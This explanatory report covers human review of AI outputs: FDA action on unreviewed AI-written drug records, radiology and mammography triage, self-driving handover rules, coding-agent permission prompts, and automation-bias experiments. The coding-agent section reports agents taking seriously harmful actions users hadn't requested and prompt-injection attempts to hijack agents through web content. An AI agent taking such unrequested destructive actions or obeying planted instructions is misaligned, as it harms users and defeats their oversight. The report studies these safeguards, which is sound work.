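*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 2 April to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents properly, which violated an existing rule on quality control. If the company resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear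 any AI output used for good manufacturing practice (GMP) work.

One of the errors was an omission. The law requires companies to validate their manufacturing process before selling drugs, and this company had not. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. A confidence score on each document would not have flagged the missing advice, because there was nothing to score. Someone who knew the rules would have had to notice the omission.

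Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises companies that they remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including what it omits. The FDA's letter is less informative about how well-run factories use AI, because inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

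### Chest X-rays

In the Danish study from the first section, the AI tool could have cleared only 7.8% of films correctly. In a later study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, the same group (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested how much that share depends on the threshold. They applied a commercial tool to films from 1,961 adults, of which 1,231 were abnormal and 730 were not. They tried three thresholds, each set to give a different sensitivity. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

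| Sensitivity | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared | Share left for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 91% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 82% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 79% |

Loosening the limit from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal films but misses about 11 more abnormal ones. The next step clears only 41 more normal films and misses about 12 more abnormal ones, so a hospital that took it would miss far more abnormal films for each additional normal film cleared.

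How serious the misses are also matters. When the researchers loosened the limit until the tool was as sensitive as the hospitals' own radiology reports, at 87.2%, it missed critical findings on 27 films, while the reports missed them on 14. Two systems with the same number of errors can differ in how much harm they do, and a network that sets its limit by sensitivity alone would overlook this difference.

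Most of the Danish films were abnormal, which left few for the tool to clear. Abnormal films are less common in screening. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence review that focuses on preventive examinations, puts the share of chest X-rays with pathology at 1% to 20%. Suppose 10% of 10,000 screening films are abnormal and the tool performs as it did in Denmark at 99.0% sensitivity. It would clear about 4,240 normal films and 10 abnormal ones, leaving 58% of the films for the radiologists. About one cleared film in 425 would be abnormal, compared with one in 30 in the Danish sample. Real screening films may be harder to classify, since people without symptoms probably have subtler disease.

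In both settings, the tool releases only normal reports, so a radiologist reads even the films it classifies as diseased with high confidence. This works like the stricter limit for "no acute findings" that followed from the cost rule. An unusual film goes to a radiologist by default unless it looks convincingly normal, as the three-year-old's film did.

Both Danish studies were retrospective, so no patient's report depended on the tool and the researchers didn't test deadlines or a backlog. In practice, a flagged film would join the ordinary reporting queue. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit recommends first auditing old films, then having radiologists check the product's reports for a period. Autonomous reporting is still debated in Britain. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’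 chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) ask whether the country can remove humans from the process.

### Breast screening

A more cautious use of a trigger is to decide how many people read an image. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The developer calibrated the scores so that each covers roughly a tenth of screening examinations.

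Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group, a reduction of 44%. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The share of women with a false alarm was almost the same in both groups.

Researchers needed more time to estimate how many cancers screening missed. They estimate this from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI procedure wasn't much worse, which it did.

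This is much stronger evidence than the chest X-ray studies provide, because the researchers randomised real patients and followed them up. However, they tested the whole procedure, not the rule about second readings alone. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas. Those marks may account for more of the extra cancers found than the rule does.

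The trial also doesn't support releasing results unread, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The score estimates the risk of cancer, not how unfamiliar the image is, so an unusual image with a low score got one reader, like any other low-scoring image. If the software had confidently missed a cancer in that image, the reader could still have caught it.

### Driving

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for cars that drive themselves on certain roads while a driver sits ready to take over. The first version, which took effect in 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot received the first approval in December 2021. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

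When the car nears the limits of its intended domain, it issues a transition demand, which is an instruction to the driver to take back control. The procedure has several stages:

1. For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, such as unmapped roadworks, it must issue the demand when it detects the problem.
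2. The car keeps driving while it waits. After 4 seconds at most, it must make the warning more intense.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking no harder than 4 m/s².
4. After a severe fault in the car or its software, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

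These numbers determine how far ahead the car has to recognise a limit. At 130 km/h, it covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the motorway ends. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 201 metres.

The car also checks whether the driver is able to respond. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car looks for signs of alertness such as blinking and head movements. If it can't confirm that the driver is available, it gives a warning and, after 15 seconds at most, issues a transition demand. The absence of a reviewer is therefore itself a trigger. The hospital network could likewise check that a radiologist is on duty to read the review queue before it lets the model release any reports.

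As with other triggers, the car can hand over only if it detects the problem, so it won't issue a transition demand for an obstacle that its software misclassifies as a shadow. The fallback is also dangerous if it leaves the car stationary in a motorway lane, and many cars stopping at once can block a road, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that can steer and brake but leave the driver responsible throughout. The driver must supervise continuously, and the car issues warnings when the driver stops paying attention. UN negotiators drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. It also covers vehicles with no driver on board, which can't rely on a person in the driving seat to take over.

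### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission based on the type of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that by default in March 2026, users had to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Neither the agent's confidence nor how unusual the action was affected whether it needed approval.

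Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the radiologist who approves 95% of flagged drafts, that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. This may be because people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, or because plans are more often unsatisfactory, since a user may reject one as a matter of taste.

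Many users have also weakened the trigger. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such behaviour to "approval fatigue", which resembles the alert fatigue described earlier.

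Anthropic compared approval prompts with an automated check in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. The researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

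In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

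A person therefore reviews far fewer actions, mostly those the classifier found suspicious, which could make each prompt more informative. But the fallback is the same kind of prompt on which the testers did so badly. Users might be more attentive to a prompt that follows three blocks than to the fiftieth routine one, though the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

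In an outside evaluation, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent with malicious instructions in web pages and other content failed in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against the same models without the check, so the check had almost no room to improve the result.

False alarms are harder to judge. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of blocks that were justified. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, a rule based on consequences.

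### When the law requires review

Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) puts a rule of that kind into law. A health insurer's medical director must individually review every denial of a claim on the basis of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The same applies when the insurer refuses prior authorisation (approval a doctor requests before treatment). The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The act took effect after 30 June 2026.

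Under the act, the director must review a denial even if the insurer's software is 99.9% confident that a scan is unnecessary, but the insurer can approve the scan without review even if the software is only 60% confident that it is necessary. In terms of the cost rule, the legislature treated a wrong denial as so much worse than a wrong approval that it required review of every denial, whatever the software's confidence. Unlike a confidence limit, this guarantees that patients with unusual conditions aren't denied care without review, even if the software doesn't identify them as unusual.

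An earlier Arizona House version of the act began with the words "artificial intelligence may not be used to deny a claim", but the final text never mentions AI. It is broader in that it also covers a simple checklist or a junior employee's recommendation. It is also more permissive, since an insurer can still use AI to recommend a denial. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, which fits the final text better than calling it a ban on AI in denials would.

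A rule like this can't adjust to the reviewer's workload. The hospital network can adjust its limit as the queue changes, but an Arizona insurer with too many cases has to deny fewer of them, find more time for review or let the denials wait. The director may also see the software's recommendation before forming an opinion. The act sets no minimum review time and requires no record of what the director examined, so an outsider would struggle to tell an independent judgement from a quick signature.

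## Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

A signature is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a case, so researchers deliberately give reviewers wrong AI outputs and record what they do. In most of these experiments, the wrong outputs made people less accurate, but the size of the effect varied greatly with the reviewer's experience and the kind of error.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something wrong that the system reported, such as a nodule that isn't there. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something because the system didn't flag it. The draft report on the three-year-old could lead to an error of omission, because "No acute findings" gives the radiologist no particular spot to check and she has to find the pneumonia in the left lung by herself.

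### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) credits the clearest estimate of automation bias to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

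| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives the minimum catch rate, because a radiologist may have noticed that a suggestion was wrong but chosen another wrong rating. Even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time.

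Experience offered more protection against AI errors in a study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans, such as marking a harmless loop in a vessel as an aneurysm.

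The three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked vessels as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these vessels with AI, compared with 9 without it. The three specialists in brain imaging rated the vessels as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings both times. The middle group went from 18 to 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

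The same software also raised the beginners' sensitivity for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, and the average reading time for all nine radiologists fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital that removed the AI to avoid the bias would lose both benefits.

The experiment closest to the hospital network's problem used chest X-rays. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They read the X-rays once without AI and three times with "AI results" that the researchers had made up. Twelve of these results were wrong (eight false alarms and four missed cancers). The researchers analysed only five radiologists' readings because the sixth hadn't fully believed the cover story.

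On the eight healthy films with a false alarm, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan 51% of the time without AI and 81% to 86% of the time with it. These films were evidently difficult. Each session also included only 40 readings of them, so the 51% could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 82%.

### Overlooking what the AI didn't flag

Missed cancers are the more worrying error for a network that releases normal reports. Bernstein and colleagues paired four films that showed a cancer with a made-up AI result of "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers on their own and between 21% and 33% with the AI result. Each session had only 20 such readings, so the exact percentages mean little, but the increase was statistically significant in all three AI sessions.

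*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a real product and experienced readers. Ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with software that marks suspicious regions and scores each one out of 100. On the 14 mammograms where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

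Older software had a similar effect. In an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues summarise, readers identified 46% of such cancers without computer assistance, while a separate group who used it identified 21%.

False alarms had the opposite effect on the screening readers. On the 14 healthy mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI had put three marks. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in it without AI, but only two did with AI.

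This conflicts with the chest X-ray results, where false alarms misled radiologists. One possible reason is that the screening software showed a score for each region it marked, and a reader might reasonably take a low score as reassurance. It marked every region that scored 10 or more, and the three marks in the example scored 35, 35 and 10. The radiologists in the chest study saw only "abnormal" or "normal". Experience may also matter, as it did for the aneurysm scans.

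Even experienced readers were much worse at noticing what the AI had missed, perhaps because they can examine and dismiss a mark but have nothing to direct their attention when the AI leaves one out. Kim and colleagues noted that many of their radiologists assumed the software was highly sensitive and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Eye tracking in the screening study provides some evidence that readers paid less attention when using AI. For cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. That difference is small compared with the 32-percentage-point drop in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at the cancers and decided they were harmless.

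In routine use, such misses can go unnoticed for a long time. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about a dangerous reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez reports that the test covered 38,455 hospital stays and that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors can't observe a miss rate because they see one patient at a time.

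### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis with fluent reasons for it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a study of how this affects doctors. They published the results as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

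Other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unchanged advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The effect appeared even though using ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

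These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same sound advice. If those cases were unaffected, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. Some of that gap comes from good advice helping the first group. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether the second group would have done better alone.

Sánchez suggests that a conclusion in fluent prose is harder to check than a mark on an image. A radiologist can look at a marked region in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. This would explain why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

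Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from physicians who had a chatbot's help in their consultations with notes from physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and they didn't differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. It doesn't show how they handled the chatbot's wrong advice, which may have been too rare to affect the comparison.

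### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial didn't measure which.

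For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers online to read X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant received three of 21 examinations and decided whether the images showed any abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's yes-or-no answer with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

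With two possible answers, anyone who is wrong when the AI is right has contradicted it. The reported accuracy figures can therefore be turned into rates of agreement:

| | Agreed with the AI before seeing its feedback | Agreed after seeing its answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 49% | 63% |
| AI was wrong | 38% | 43% |

The AI's answer raised agreement by 13 points when it was right and by 5 when it was wrong, so participants showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they contradicted a correct AI in 37% of their decisions. Some of this scepticism was reasonable, given how often the AI was wrong. Many participants also viewed the images on a phone, which probably lowered their accuracy throughout.

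Wrongly rejected drafts could cancel out the benefit of review. On an ordinary day at the hospital network, 557 of the 585 flagged drafts are right and 28 are wrong. Suppose the radiologists corrected all 28 but also replaced 5% of the right drafts with wrong reports. They would introduce 28 new errors, leaving as many as before the review. A change that makes reviewers more suspicious therefore needs testing on correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

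### What changes when errors are rare

Reviewers in these experiments saw far more errors than they would at work.

| Experiment | Source of the AI outputs | Wrong outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 correct ones | 30% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Simulated | 12 of 90 chest X-rays | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues | Commercial product, selected scans | 10 of 20 brain scans | 50% |
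| Taib and colleagues | Commercial product, selected cases | 28 of 60 mammograms | 47% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Research model | 9 of 21 examinations | 43% |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o with inserted errors | 3 of 6 cases, in one of two groups | 50% |

In the hospital example, about 5% of flagged drafts and 2% of all drafts are wrong. The experiments had so few readers that they needed a higher error rate to measure anything. They also put no patients at risk, and a radiologist may read more carefully when a real person's treatment depends on it.

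Because of these limits, the experiments are poor evidence of how many patients automation bias harms, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers accept its errors. The experiments exaggerate how often the AI is wrong, but they may understate how often reviewers accept its errors, because people who see many errors become wary. In the radiography study, trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after only three examinations. A radiologist whose AI is right 95% of the time sees few errors that would prompt the same wariness.

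Rare errors are also harder to recognise. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow that is ten times as common on films with a wrong draft as on films with a right one. If half of all drafts are wrong, as in several of the experiments, this draft has a 91% chance of being wrong. If only one draft in 21 is wrong, the chance is 33%. A radiologist who rejects drafts only when they are probably wrong would reject this one in the first case and accept it in the second. Her estimate would be sound both times, but accepting the draft would carry a one-in-three chance of missing a pneumonia, far above the 5% at which the cost rule justified a review.

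This shift in judgement is one plausible cause of the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Another is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, doubts that AI triage would do much to counter it. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), he puts the share of North American screening mammograms with disease at about 0.4%. If an AI removed half of the examinations, all of them healthy, the share among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. Similarly, escalation makes wrong drafts about twice as common in the hospital's queue as among all films, but they are still rare.

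Reviewers' attention may also decline over time. The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which testers rejected fewer commands as a session went on. The test involved software commands rather than X-rays, but each session contained only one dangerous command, so the error rate was closer to that of a working system than in any of the clinical experiments.

Reviewers can become less alert when an AI has performed well for months. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change after a software update. Reviewers may also lose some of their own skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found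 growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. But the study only compared results before and after the introduction, over six months, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the difference.

None of the six experiments in the table varied the error rate to measure its effect on the catch rate. One result also goes against the idea that rarer errors are caught less often, since the volunteers who classified galaxies for Pesenti and colleagues did better on the rare class than on the common one. Radiologists probably do catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

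### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most obvious remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnosis with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other wrote down its own answers before seeing it.

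Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. But the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

This trial isn't strong evidence against judging before seeing the AI's answer. The AI scored 87% on its own and the researchers inserted no errors, so physicians mostly gained by following it. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, which the trial wasn't designed to test. The trial did show that the AI can still mislead physicians who have already answered. After seeing its analysis, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

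Physicians who judged first took modestly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. The added time may be proportionally greater for radiologists. The nine radiologists in the aneurysm study saved 43 seconds per scan by looking at the AI's marks first, and they would presumably lose much of that time if they had to search each scan unaided beforehand.

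Everett and colleagues also found that physicians can bias the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI's list is of little use as a second opinion if it repeats the physician's. The hospital network avoids this problem because its model writes the draft before any radiologist has seen the film.

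The MASAI breast screening trial used a version of this remedy, in which radiologists read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). Because the trial tested the whole procedure at once, it can't isolate the effect of the reading order.

### Marking the region and keeping the result on file

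Bernstein and colleagues designed their three AI sessions to test two other changes. In one session, the made-up AI drew a box around the suspicious region whenever its result was "abnormal". In the other two, it drew no box. The radiologists were told in one of these that the AI's result would be saved in the patient's file, and in the other that it would not be saved.

| | Result kept, no box | Result deleted, no box | Result kept, box |
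|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers when the AI missed them | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary scans after a false alarm | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The rate of missed cancers was 12 points lower with boxes than in the same condition without them, even though the AI had called these films normal and so put no box on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the films without one. But the difference amounts to two or three readings out of 20, and the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every film three times.

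The screening study is evidence against relying on marks for protection. Its software marked suspicious regions too, and readers still missed far more of the cancers it left unmarked. Checking the marks also took time. The median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although heavily marked images may have been harder to read regardless of the marks.

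Marks seem to help when the AI is usually right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and ranked them more accurately when they could see the AI's region scores. *Sharper Screening*, a report on the same study, gives average reading times of 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, not a significant difference.

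In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists deferred to the AI more when they knew that its result would be kept on file. Their rate of unnecessary scans after a false alarm was 5.5 percentage points higher than when the result would be deleted. This difference was statistically significant but corresponds to about two readings out of 40. They also missed more cancers, but that increase could be due to chance. The researchers think that agreeing with an AI on the record feels legally safer than contradicting it. Similarly, two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding that they personally doubted.

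The hospital network can't realistically delete its drafts because it needs them to investigate errors. It could instead reassure its radiologists that a reasoned disagreement won't count against them, though nobody has tested whether this would help.

### Showing uncertainty and explanations

After their first trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

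Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence for any remedy against wrong advice, because the trial randomised participants and deliberately included errors. The physicians received both kinds of signal together, so it isn't clear which helped. The running cost is small because three models do the extra work.

The approach depends on the other models detecting the error. Three other models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher inserts into one model's answer, but when mistakes arise naturally, models trained on similar data can share them.

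A model's confidence is a weaker safeguard. On one of the radiography examinations, the AI missed an abnormality while reporting 99.3% confidence in its answer. A reviewer who relied on that number would have been less likely to catch the error, just as the 96% on the girl's draft would make the draft more convincing.

Explanations of an AI's output don't always help reviewers. In the radiography study, heatmaps reduced participants' accuracy on images with an abnormality from about 66% to 58%. Accuracy then rose to 72% when participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They always saw the heatmap first, so the study doesn't show how the answer and confidence would have affected accuracy without it. Sánchez notes that heatmaps and similar methods only approximate how a model reached its result, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. An explanation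 may therefore increase a reviewer's trust without helping them spot errors.

### Training and second readers

Every physician in both of the wrong-advice trials had completed AI training. In the first trial, wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points, so a 20-hour course is not enough to prevent automation bias. But neither trial included untrained physicians, who might have done worse. The gain from the traffic lights in the second trial suggests that other measures can help trained physicians further.

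A second reader can catch errors the first one missed if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each radiologist accepts 30% of the wrong drafts she reviews. If their lapses were independent, two radiologists would both accept only 9%. But the figure could stay close to 30% if they tend to miss the same errors.

The second reader should therefore see neither the AI's draft nor the first radiologist's report. A colleague's written opinion can apparently be as misleading as an AI's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

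Breast screening programmes have studied a cheaper arrangement in which the AI is the second reader. The first reader judges the mammogram alone, so the AI can't influence her. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports on an analysis of 115,973 scans from England's health service, in which replacing the second human reader with AI raised the detection rate from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, a simulation with Australian data, found smaller gains in sensitivity, of 1.9% to 2.5%, from using AI as a second reader or as a filter for high-confidence cases. Both studies used old scans, so nobody's treatment depended on how the human readers settled their disagreements with the AI. Automation bias could return when readers settle those disagreements.

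The hospital network would find it hard to afford independent second readings by radiologists. Reading every flagged film twice would double the review work on an ordinary day to 78 hours, almost twice the hours the network pays for. The network could reserve second readings for the flagged drafts that matter most, such as a "no acute findings" on a child, where a reviewer who accepted an error would send a sick patient home.

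## Do reviewers catch what automated checks miss?

When a radiologist works alongside an automated check, her catch rate matters most on the errors that the check missed, because nobody else will stop them. Her overall catch rate can be good even if she catches few of these errors.

### Why two catch rates are not enough

Suppose the AI makes 100 errors. An automated check catches 80 of them, a radiologist who reads every film catches 60, and the network corrects any error that either catches. The number of errors left uncorrected depends on how many of the check's 20 misses the radiologist catches.

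| | Reviewer's catches among the 80 errors the check caught | Reviewer's catches among the 20 it missed | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds everything the check missed | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Their misses are independent | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| Their misses overlap | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| She finds nothing the check missed | 60 | 0 | 20 |

The general formula is

share of errors that survive = (1 − c) × (1 − h)

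where c is the check's catch rate and h is the reviewer's catch rate among the errors that the check missed. If the misses are independent, h is the same as her overall rate, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of errors survive. If she catches only 25% of what the check missed, 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% survive. A hospital that knew only the two overall rates could not tell these cases apart, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

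### Why the misses overlap

Some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that half of the 100 errors are obvious and half are subtle. The check catches all of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones, while the radiologist catches 90% and 30%. Their overall rates are still 80% and 60%. But every error that the check misses is subtle, so she catches only 30% of them, and 14 errors get past both instead of 8. This happens even if she never sees the check's result.

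The other cause is trust, since a radiologist who knows a film has passed a check may search it less carefully. In the breast screening experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they used it than when they read without it. The images were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

Hiding the check's result until the radiologist has made her own judgement can reduce how often she misses the same errors because she trusts the check. To catch errors that are hard for both her and the check to detect, she needs information or skills that the check lacks.

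The overlap can also differ between kinds of cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this by fitting a weighted combination of human and model forecasts on some topics, then applying it to a topic left out. Some topics showed little or no loss of accuracy, and the error fell on questions about closing prices. Where results changed, the change sometimes coincided with a large shift in how the human and model forecasts related to each other. An overlap that the hospital network measures on adults' films may therefore be wrong for children's.

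### Errors that the reviewer never sees

In an escalation-only design, the radiologist reads only the films that the trigger flags. Her catch rate among the errors it missed is therefore zero, however skilled she is. The flag also corrects nothing by itself, so she still has to recognise the error:

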